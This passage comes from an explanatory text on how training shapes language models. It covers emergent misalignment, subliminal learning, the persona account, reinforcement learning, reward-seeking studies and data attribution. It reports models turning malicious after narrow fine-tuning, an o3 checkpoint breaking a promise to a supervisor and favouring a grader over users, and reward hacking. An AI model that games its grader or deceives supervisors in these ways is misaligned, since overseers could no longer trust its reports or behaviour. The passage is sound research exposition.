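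Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes the model behave badly in general.

Betley and colleagues changed the training data to find out what mattered. The model stayed harmless when the assistant in the data supplied secure code, and when it supplied insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Other copies, trained to comply with harmful requests as a "jailbroken" model does, behaved differently from the copies trained on insecure code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the difference. A model with emergent misalignment can still refuse a direct request for help with something harmful, yet give sinister answers to open-ended questions.

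The effect also occurs in models other than GPT-4o and with training data other than code. Later researchers produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising each result in a long list would be, and the real results, which were included in the list, were rated highly surprising. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, see the experts' failure to predict the result as a sign that we poorly understand the inductive biases of language models.

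The experts knew how fine-tuning works and what was in the data. Gradient descent would make insecure code more probable after a request for code. But the loss contained nothing about ruling the world, so the fitting account gave them no reason to expect answers about ruling the world to change or to stay the same.

### Bad advice only about medicine

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice can fit its examples in at least two ways: by giving bad advice only on medical questions, or by giving bad answers to everything. This is another case of underspecification, but here training nearly always ends at the same kind of solution, whereas the 100 copies of BERT ended at a wide range of them.

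Soligo and colleagues tested whether a model could learn the narrow solution, which is to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned more generally. In an early version of the experiment, they trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't prevent the general misalignment, which still appeared when only a sixth of the examples were bad. With a smaller share of bad examples, the model barely learned to give bad medical advice either.

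They then added a penalty to the loss. On questions outside medicine, it measured how far the model's probabilities had moved from those of the model before fine-tuning. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which in one form is

KL = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

Here the p's are the old probabilities and the q's are the new ones. Suppose the old model gave a good answer a probability of 0.9 and a bad one 0.1. The divergence is 0.37 if fine-tuning moves both to 0.5, and zero if it leaves them unchanged.

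With the penalty, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The network could therefore represent the narrow solution, even though ordinary training didn't produce it.

The reason seems to be that the general solution fits even the medical examples better. Soligo and colleagues found that it had a lower loss on the training data and reached that loss with a smaller change to the weights. Adding random noise to the changed weights also degraded it less. When they removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model moved back to the general one.

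Oddly, a model can get better at giving bad medical advice by giving bad advice about everything. One possible explanation is that a narrow solution, which gives bad advice only on medical questions, needs an internal test for whether a question is medical, and the loss is very high when that test fails. Suppose the general solution always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow solution gives it 0.6 in 95% of cases, but only 0.001 in the 5% where the test fails, so its average loss is higher, at 0.83. However, language models are very good at recognising medical questions, which weakens this explanation.

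These findings explain much of the result in terms of fitting. The general solution has lower loss and needs less change, and gradient descent tends to find solutions of that kind. But Soligo and colleagues had to train both solutions and measure them to learn which one had these properties. They also found that fine-tuning on different datasets leads to the same direction in the model's internal activity, a pattern that goes with many kinds of bad behaviour. The model had apparently acquired a compact way to represent "harmful in general" during pre-training, and nobody has explained why.

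### Other schedules and chemistry answers

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether changing how the step size rises and falls during training could avoid the general solution without a special penalty. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice and found no run with as low a training loss as the others but clearly fewer harmful answers. Across most of their models and datasets, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

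They also tried to predict which questions a model would answer badly after narrow fine-tuning. Before the fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each question. That activity accounted for between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmful the later answers were. The method therefore predicts behaviour from the starting weights, although the researchers first had to fit their formula to the scores on other questions.

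One experiment used human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, to avoid data written by other language models. Fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers made the models more harmful in general, and fine-tuning on the most upvoted answers did too, though by less.

A good answer about chemistry is not an example of bad behaviour. Zhang and colleagues discuss a different process, catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier because it is training on something else. Any further training might therefore make a model forget some of its safety training. Forgetting can't explain all of the harm, because the copies that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code stayed harmless. But it may explain part of the harm in experiments that lack such a control.

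### What kind of person writes insecure code?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, explain emergent misalignment in *The Persona Selection Model* in terms of the characters a model can imitate, without mentioning weights or losses. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum thread, a model has to keep track of who is writing and what that person is like, so pre-training teaches it to imitate an enormous range of characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant.

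On this account, you can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request, because training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is unlikely to be a competent, ethical helper and fairly likely to be malicious, and a malicious character also gives nasty answers to other questions.

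A made-up example shows how quickly training on insecure code could shift a model towards a malicious character. The Assistant could be either a well-meaning character, who writes insecure code 10% of the time by accident, or a malicious one, who writes it 80% of the time. At first the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the well-meaning character. The malicious character is eight times as likely to write insecure code, so each insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by eight. After three examples the odds are 512 to 99 in favour of the malicious character, a probability of 84%. If the user asks for insecure code, however, both characters will supply it, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 in favour of the well-meaning one.

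That explains the result with the computer security class. The insecure code is the same, but it is no longer evidence of bad character. Developers now use this as a remedy, called inoculation prompting. When they can't remove a bad behaviour from the training data, they change the user's request so that the behaviour looks acceptable.

The same reasoning applies to some results unrelated to harm. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." The training included no examples of an assistant answering in German, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

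If the account is right, good behaviour learned in one area should spread to others, as bad behaviour does. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model's scores improved on dozens of tests of aligned and helpful behaviour, including tests in areas outside its training.

A description of a character is also much shorter than a dataset. "The assistant in these examples is malicious" sums up 6,000 coding exchanges, and someone can use it to predict answers to questions that the exchanges don't cover. A defender of the fitting account needs this kind of short summary of the data.

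But the summary gives only the direction of the change, not its size. In the example with two characters, 6,000 insecure answers would make malice almost certain, whereas the real GPT-4o gave hostile answers to a fifth of the selected questions. The summary also leaves open which character training will favour, since bad medical advice could come from somebody malicious, incompetent or sarcastic. Marks and colleagues say the idea isn't new. Versions of it were in circulation by 2022, yet the surveyed experts were still surprised in 2025.

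Zhang and colleagues suspect that talk of personas may be "more high level and correlational than mechanistic". A shift towards a toxic personality might only be an increase in the probability of unpleasant text that was already in the pre-training data. Their own chemistry result is hard to explain by a change in persona, because people who write highly rated answers are presumably competent and helpful.

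Another objection is that a persona selected earlier may not last through training by reward. According to the essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, a model's character can change a lot during such training, because rewarding results favours whatever reasoning produces them. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they leave open whether the model behind the Assistant persona could have aims of its own.

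Betley has since suggested describing models by their cognitive patterns, a vocabulary closer to the training process (*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, 2026). A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that affects what it does in certain contexts, and training can make it more or less influential. This would at least let researchers ask which examples strengthen which pattern, whereas "the Assistant became more malicious" is harder to connect to a particular update.

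Some predictions of this more mechanical kind already work. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, studied Olmo 3, an open language model, during a stage of training that uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They compared the model's internal activity on the two answers in each pair with directions that stand for particular values. Without doing any training, they predicted how the model's values would change, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between prediction and result. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean they had put every change in the right order.)

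### Owls in the numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which, unlike the earlier ones, reading the training data would not reveal that anything was wrong with it.

Researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every continuation containing anything except numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same original model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

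Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different starting models, and also when they put the number lists into the student's prompt instead of training on them. So the numbers affect a model only through an update to its weights, and only if those weights resemble the teacher's. They don't contain a code for "owl" that any reader could learn.

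The two-weight model from the previous sections can reproduce the effect. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0. The input (1, 0) stands for a question about owls, and the input (1, 1) stands for a request for numbers. The output stands for how strongly the response favours owls.

Suppose we train the teacher to output 1 for the owl question. Its weights become (1, 0), so it now also outputs 1 for the number request, instead of 0. We then train the student to copy the teacher's answer to the number request. Both inputs are 1 for that request, so gradient descent raises both weights equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5). The student now outputs 0.5 for the owl question, half the teacher's output, even though none of its training examples were about owls.

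Now suppose the student is a different model, in which the number request has the input (−1, 1). Training it to copy the same answer gives weights of (−0.5, 0.5) and a score of −0.5 for enthusiasm about owls. The result differs because the two tasks are connected differently in this model.

### One step of gradient descent

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for small steps. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights. Let v be the list of small changes training made to the teacher's weights, and let g be the gradient of any one output, rather than of the loss.

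The teacher's output differs from the student's by about g·v, the inner product of the two lists. To close this gap, gradient descent moves the student's weights along g, in proportion to the size of the gap:

student's step = η (g·v) g

To see how far this takes the student in the teacher's direction, take the inner product of the step with v:

η (g·v) × (g·v) = η (g·v)²

Because a square is never negative, the student moves either at least partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, whatever the output is about. The same holds for many outputs, because their squares add up. If the teacher's step lowered its loss on loving owls, then a small enough step by the student also lowers that loss, unless the two steps are at right angles.

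For the toy student, v is (1, 0) and g is (1, 1), so their overlap g·v is 1, which is positive. In the model with the input (−1, 1), the student no longer shares the teacher's gradient, and the argument no longer holds.

Here the mathematics of fitting explains an effect that a careful reader of the data would have missed. The effect is also an exception to Davis's advice to treat the model as its dataset, since training on the same lists of numbers produces a model that favours owls from one starting point and nothing unusual from another.

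The theorem covers less than the experiment. It concerns one tiny step in which the student copies the teacher's outputs exactly, whereas real students take many steps on sampled numbers. In the owl experiment, the teacher and the student also had identical weights, so v is zero, and the teacher's preference for owls came only from its instructions. Applying the theorem therefore requires assuming that the instructions act much like a small change to the weights.

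### When the effect disappears

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on a technical detail of fine-tuning. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and adds a restricted correction to them. For a layer with weights W₀, the new weights are

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

where α is a constant, and B and A are two narrow tables of numbers that training adjusts. The number r, called the rank, is the width of B and the height of A. A layer with 3,000 inputs and 3,000 outputs has 9 million weights, but a correction of rank 8 has only 48,000 adjustable numbers.

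Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small Qwen model with several animals. The table shows how often the student's answers mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. The labels "Qwen" and "ChatGPT" refer to the name in a standard opening instruction, such as "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI."

| Name in training | Name in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
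|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 16.8 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 36.0 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

When the names match, the preference rises with the LoRA rank and then falls. The effect disappears when training adjusts all the weights without LoRA. The name matters because the student seems to attach the preference to it. When Nief and colleagues applied the correction only while the network was processing the word "Qwen", they recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. Little of it remained when they applied the correction everywhere except at that word.

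Some researchers conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which establishes the direction of one small training step but not how much of the trait remains after thousands of steps. A student trained with LoRA has few adjustable numbers, so it may have to match the teacher's digits through a change that also affects which animals it prefers. A student with more adjustable numbers can match the digits in other ways. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation holds for the GPT models in the original study.

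### Training without correct answers

In reinforcement learning, a grader gives each of the model's answers a score, called the reward, and nobody supplies a desired output for the model to copy. The grader may be a person, a program or another model.

The aim is to raise the average reward. If p(y) is the probability of answer y and R(y) is its reward, the average is the sum of p(y)R(y) over all possible answers. Only p depends on the parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of p is p times the gradient of ln p, so

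gradient of average reward = average of R(y) × gradient of ln p(y)

where the average on the right is over answers that the model itself produces. This is the policy gradient. Training estimates it from a batch of answers and moves the parameters in that direction. Nobody needs to know how the grader works, since its scores enter the formula only as numbers.

Pre-training lowers −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next token in a document, so it follows the gradient of ln p. Reinforcement learning also follows the gradient of ln p, but for the model's own answers, with each answer weighted by its reward. A reinforcement learning update is therefore like a fine-tuning step on those weighted answers.

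In practice, researchers compare a model's answers to the same question. A common method, GRPO, calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model tries 17 × 23 eight times and answers 391 twice and 381 six times. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each 391 has an advantage of 1.73 and each 381 has one of −0.58. The update makes 391 more probable and 381 less probable. If all eight answers are 381, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

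Whether this training counts as fitting a function depends partly on how "fitting" is defined. It still uses gradients to adjust a network's parameters. But the fitting account describes training as matching a function to examples, and here there is no set of examples to match. The model generates its own training data, which change as the model changes, so nobody can read them in advance.

### Keys and hammers

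Because the model generates its own training data, the result depends heavily on what it already tends to do. Suppose it gives the right answer with probability p and one wrong answer otherwise, and let s be the difference between their scores before the network turns scores into probabilities. The average reward then rises with s at the rate p(1 − p), which is about 0.19 at p = 0.25 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001. Training therefore raises the right answer's score about 190 times more slowly when the model gives that answer one time in a thousand than when it gives it one time in four.

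*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tests this with models that can keep using a key, which usually works, or switch to a hammer. When the models' original training text contained enough switches, reinforcement learning taught them to switch at the right moments. They learned this in nine out of ten runs with small groups of answers when one in every 23 decisions in the text was a switch. When switches were rarer, the models hardly ever tried the hammer, so they were hardly ever rewarded for using it but were still rewarded for using the key. The training then reduced the already small probability of using the hammer by a quarter to a half.

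In one run, however, a model never tried the hammer under one of the rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule still rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned from other rules. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a formula that allows for this. The change in one answer's probability is the sum of contributions from many other answers, including answers to other prompts, and each contribution depends on how strongly the two answers are linked. Updates for more common answers can even make an unusual but correct answer less likely.

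The formula has the same form as equations that biologists use for natural selection. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar one to forecast behaviour. In each batch, the weight of a behaviour, on a logarithmic scale, changes by

c × (share of answers that show the behaviour) × (their average advantage)

where c is a constant for the training recipe. A behaviour in 20% of answers with an advantage of 0.5 therefore gains as much as one in 10% of answers with an advantage of 1. How common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning was already a useful guide to how common it would be afterwards, but some behaviours changed dramatically. Adding the advantage made the forecasts more accurate.

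An explanation based on the training rule clearly succeeds here. But it covers one behaviour at a time, so somebody has to decide which behaviours to count. If two behaviours earn exactly the same reward, the advantage is the same for both.

### Doing the task or pleasing the grader

A model might write correct code because the user wants it, or because a grader will run tests on it. Researchers have worried about this pair of motives for years. As long as the tests reward what the user wants, both motives lead to the same code and the same reward.

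*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. This differs from reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) illustrates the difference with a program that learned to spin a boat in circles for points in a racing game. It was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a grader. Conversely, a model might consider cheating on a test, work out that a grader would probably catch it, and write honest code. That model is seeking reward and behaving as intended, but its reason for behaving well is unreliable.

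Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model sides with its grader or with users by changing what it had learned about their preferences. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped. The documents never showed a model acting on the preferences they described. If each copy writes code in the style it learned the grader rewards, the model is siding with the grader.

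Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise that as a test. The documents' contrast between the grader's preferences and someone else's also matters, because a model that read only about the grader's might have inferred that users like the same style.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. The researchers also tested a version that another group had trained to cheat on tests. The gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for the cheating one.

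They then applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model favoured the grader more at later stages than at earlier ones. When the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and the company's leadership, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little.

One test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but the task then turned out to be impossible without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

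| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's honesty depended almost entirely on what the documents had taught it about the grader. If they had taught it that graders reward honesty, a developer testing it would have found it fairly trustworthy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a simpler case. A user asks for a random odd number, but stray text next to the request mentions a grader that rewards even numbers. A late version of the model reasons that it should output an even number and answers 4.

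These results concern unfinished versions of one model on particular kinds of task, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. So reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but it doesn't always do so.

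### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

The rule that rewarded behaviour spreads also suggests that a model is more likely to become a reward-seeker when it trains on many kinds of task. A trick that works in one kind of task is reinforced only when the model trains on that task, whereas working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of them. The shared weight in the example of the ten cats had the same advantage, because every picture adjusted it.

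Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. On each kind, the model uses a trick specific to that kind in 10% of its answers and reasons about the grader in 1%, and both earn the same advantage. Each trick appears in 10% of answers over 100 updates, while reasoning about the grader appears in 1% of answers over all 1,000, so they gain equally. If the same 1,000 updates are spread over 100 kinds of task, each trick gets only 10 updates, and reasoning about the grader gains ten times as much as any one trick. This ignores how the percentages change during training, but it shows how training on more kinds of task can favour a behaviour that starts out rare but is rewarded on all of them.

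The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller toy model. In this model, reasoning about reward dominates by the end of training if the training is varied enough, however rare that reasoning was at the start. Rarer reasoning needs more variety, and the boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives researchers a way to test this kind of argument with measurements. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several models and training setups. Such measurements could show whether variety favours reward-seeking in real training as it does in the toy models.

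Developers usually add variety for the opposite reason, hoping that a model trained on many kinds of task will learn to do what people want in general because narrow tricks will stop working. But doing what people want and pleasing the grader both work across tasks, so variety alone doesn't determine which one the model learns. The grader's mistakes might determine it, since a model that pleases the grader earns more reward wherever the grader and the user disagree. The negative result on Olmo 3 would fit the toy models if Olmo 3's training was less varied than o3's, but checking that would require comparing the two training runs.

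## Explaining a single output

Højmark and colleagues found out what o3 was responding to by training copies of it on different documents and comparing many answers. Usually, though, someone has only one model and one puzzling answer. They can look for an explanation in the arithmetic that produced the answer, the training examples that set the weights, or the intermediate steps that the arithmetic carries out.

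### Every multiplication

For the line y = wx with w = 2, the output at x = 3 is 6 because 2 × 3 = 6. That multiplication is the whole calculation, and it is enough to explain the output.

A chatbot's output is also the result of arithmetic. The computer only multiplies, adds and applies simple functions, and it can record every step from the question to the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such a record the straightforward explanation, which amounts to a formal proof that the network f gives the output y for the input x. They also call it trivial, because every network has one for every input. They say it is typically not a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

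The larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and nearly all of them take part in at least one multiplication. Someone who read through these multiplications would only confirm that the model outputs 391, which they already knew. At one multiplication per second, without stopping, this would take about 1,550 years for a single token.

Besides being long, the record doesn't isolate the cause of an answer. If one model answers 391 to 17 × 23 and another answers 381, their records differ in almost every line, and the reason for the different answers is buried among billions of differences that don't matter. The record also doesn't show which number to change to correct the second model, and it covers only 17 × 23, so 18 × 23 needs a separate record.

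Ayonrinde and Jaburi think of a good explanation as a kind of compression. For example, a formula and a starting point can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions. But a compressed computer file of the list is also short, and no easier to understand than the list, so the short version must also be one that a person can use. How much detail it needs depends on what the person wants to do with it.

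The full record has the advantage that it can't be wrong. A shorter explanation leaves things out, and somebody has to check that the omissions didn't matter.

### A sum over the training examples

The line gives 6 at x = 3 because w is 2, and w is 2 because of the points (1, 2) and (2, 4). We can work out how much of the 6 came from each point.

Training started at w = 0, so the output at x = 3 was 0. In the first step, the output for (1, 2) was too low by 2. With a step size of 0.1, this point raised w by 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2. The output for (2, 4) was too low by 4, and this point raised w by 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8. The output at x = 3 is 3w, so the first point raised it by 0.6 and the second by 2.4.

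| Step | Error at (1, 2) | Error at (2, 4) | Added at x = 3 by (1, 2) | Added at x = 3 by (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| All later steps | | | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 1.2 | 4.8 |

So (1, 2) contributed 1.2 of the 6, and (2, 4) contributed 4.8. The second point contributed four times as much because both its input and its error were always twice as large.

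Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that the same bookkeeping works for any model trained by gradient descent. A small step changes the output f(x) by the inner product of two lists: the gradient of f(x), and the changes to the parameters. Those changes are themselves a sum over the training examples. Example i contributes the gradient of its own output, f(xᵢ), multiplied by the step size η and by a number eᵢ for how strongly the loss pushes that output up or down. (For half the squared error, eᵢ is the desired output minus the actual one.) Putting these together gives

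change in f(x) = η × sum over i of eᵢ × [gradient of f(x) · gradient of f(xᵢ)]

The inner product in brackets measures how similar x and xᵢ are for this network. It is large when parameter changes that raise the output for xᵢ also raise the output for x. For the line, the gradient of the output is the input, so the similarities of x = 3 to the two points are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. The first step then gives 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6 and 0.1 × 4 × 6 = 2.4, as in the table.

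Adding up all the steps gives

f(x) = output before training + contribution of example 1 + … + contribution of example n

Nothing in the derivation depends on the number of layers, so it covers a chatbot as well as a line.

### Small steps and large models

If the gradients change as the parameters move, the formula is exact only for extremely small steps. For the line, the gradients stay the same, so the step size makes no difference. They do change for the network y = v·max(0, ux) from the first section, where u and v both start at 1 and the single example has input 1 and target 2. The loss there was the squared error rather than half of it, so eᵢ is twice the difference between the desired and actual outputs, or 2 at the start. With a step size of 0.1, the formula gives a new output of 1 + 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 1.4. The output actually rose to 1.44, because raising u also increased the effect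 of raising v. With a step size of 0.01, the formula gives 1.04 and the true value is 1.0404.

Real training takes many steps of moderate size. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) extends the theorem to step sizes that change during training, as they do in practice. Domingos thought the theorem would probably hold for other variants of gradient descent, but left the proof open.

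The scale of the calculation is a bigger obstacle. Splitting one output into its contributions would require the gradient for every training example at the moment training used it, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For DeepSeek's model, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, that comes to about 5 × 10²⁵ numbers.

### Does the model look up its examples?

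Domingos argued from his theorem that deep networks are approximately kernel machines. A kernel machine is an older kind of program that stores its training examples, measures how similar a new input is to each of them, and adds up their outputs, weighted by similarity. He argued that this approximate equivalence casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new ways to represent their data. If he is right, the sufficiency claim has its best argument yet, since a weighted sum of training examples would fully explain every output.

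The theorem doesn't establish that much, because its measure of similarity comes from the gradients of the network itself at every stage of training, whereas an ordinary kernel machine uses a fixed rule. The measure therefore already includes whatever the network has learned. Domingos also notes that the weights on the examples depend on the new input, unlike those of a typical kernel machine. For example, when a network learns to add on a circle, a sum of this kind, with an extra term for weight decay, describes its outputs both while it is still memorising and after it has switched to the circular method. Finding out why different pairs of numbers began to count as similar still requires studying the network.

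The sum also describes the model's history, which can be very different from what the model does in use. Given the input 3, the fitted line computes 2 × 3 and does not refer to either point.

A training point's contribution to a prediction can differ from how much the prediction would change without that point. The point (2, 4) contributed 4.8 of the 6, but training on (1, 2) alone still gives w = 2, so the prediction is still 6.

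### Influence functions

An influence function, a tool from statistics, measures how fast an output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less in the loss.

The original two points are no use for illustrating this, since the answer is zero for both. Suppose instead that the second point is (2, 5). No line y = wx passes through both points. The best compromise is w = 2.4, which predicts 7.2 at x = 3. The influence of an example on f(x) is

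−(gradient of f(x)) · H⁻¹ (gradient of that example's loss)

where H is the curvature of the total loss. For the point (2, 5), using half the sum of the squared errors, this is −3 × (1/5) × (−0.4) = 0.24. Counting the point a tenth less should therefore lower the prediction by 0.024, to 7.176, and retraining gives 7.174. Removing the point altogether should lower the prediction to 6.96, but retraining gives 6. The influence function extends a straight line from the current model, so it works well for small changes to the data and badly for removing half of it.

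In a large network, H is a table with a row and a column for every parameter, which makes it too big to compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by Roger Grosse and colleagues, used an approximation to apply the method to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, larger than anyone had managed before. The researchers wanted to explain an AI assistant's answers, but they studied smaller models than the one behind it because of the cost. Since the patterns of influence varied a lot with model size, they weren't sure how far their conclusions applied to the assistant.

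### Tall mountains and slopes

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used the same approximation to compare two kinds of question. For two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, the study scored 5 million pre-training documents by their influence on each answer. Forty questions asked for facts, such as the height of the world's tallest mountain. The other forty required some reasoning, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line.

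The answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, it almost never appeared there, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents.

Among the reasoning questions, a document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to others, and the highest-ranked documents often contained a formula or code for calculating a slope. Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving answers.

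If the same is true of multiplication, searching the training data for "17 × 23 = 391" usually won't help. The data would explain the answer only in the sense that the model was trained on many pages about how to multiply. Those pages probably include both the schoolbook method and the trick of computing 20² − 3², so they wouldn't show which one the model uses.

Nobody could fully check the estimates behind these findings. Scoring the entire training set for one question would have taken about as much compute as pre-training, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. They tested the method on a smaller scale by removing influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retraining. Accuracy dropped significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

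### Checking by retraining

The standard check is to remove a random part of the training data, retrain, and compare the new loss on a test question with the predicted loss. Researchers repeat this for many random parts and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

Chance differences between training runs can hide the effect of a single example, so measuring that effect means averaging over many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) reports in its appendix that it took 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing 50 examples, one at a time, from a training set of 1,024 sequences.

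In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid this noise by fixing the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data. Their method applies the chain rule backwards through every step of the training run, as backpropagation does through the layers of a network. This gives the exact influence of each example, which is usually approximated.

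When they removed a random 1% of the data, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a 2-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The correlation fell when they removed as much as 20%, for the same reason that the influence function failed on the point (2, 5).

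But explaining one output this way takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed to explain many outputs. A single backward pass can handle a weighted mixture of outputs, and a few well-chosen mixtures are enough to estimate the influences on each output.

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, November 2026) found a more serious limit when it tested the method on small language models trained from scratch, half on web text and half on arithmetic. In the smaller model (86 million parameters), the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with each step backwards. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% multiplies a number by about 10⁵³, and almost half of the influence scores became too large for the computer to store. Capping the growth made the scores finite but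 nearly useless, with correlations of about 0.2. The method did work over short stretches of training, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.99 for stretches of 100 steps in a model with 152 million parameters.

Even these accurate scores applied to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the new ranking of the same pieces of text was almost uncorrelated with the earlier one. So an accurate list of the examples behind one model's output may be wrong for a model that differs only in its random seed, as one would expect from the hundred copies of BERT.

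The kinds of text that mattered were much more consistent. The test problems asked the model to add and then multiply, as in (7 + 45) × 3 = 156, although the training data only showed multiplication followed by addition. After further training without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems. It solved 148 when the researchers instead removed the same amount of text at random, and 126 when they removed isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176. The worked examples were in the same format as the test, so part of their effect may have come from teaching the format.

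### Text that a model has memorised

Sometimes a single training document explains nearly all of an output. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got the language model GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word. The passages included people's contact details and long random identifiers, some of which occurred in only one training document.

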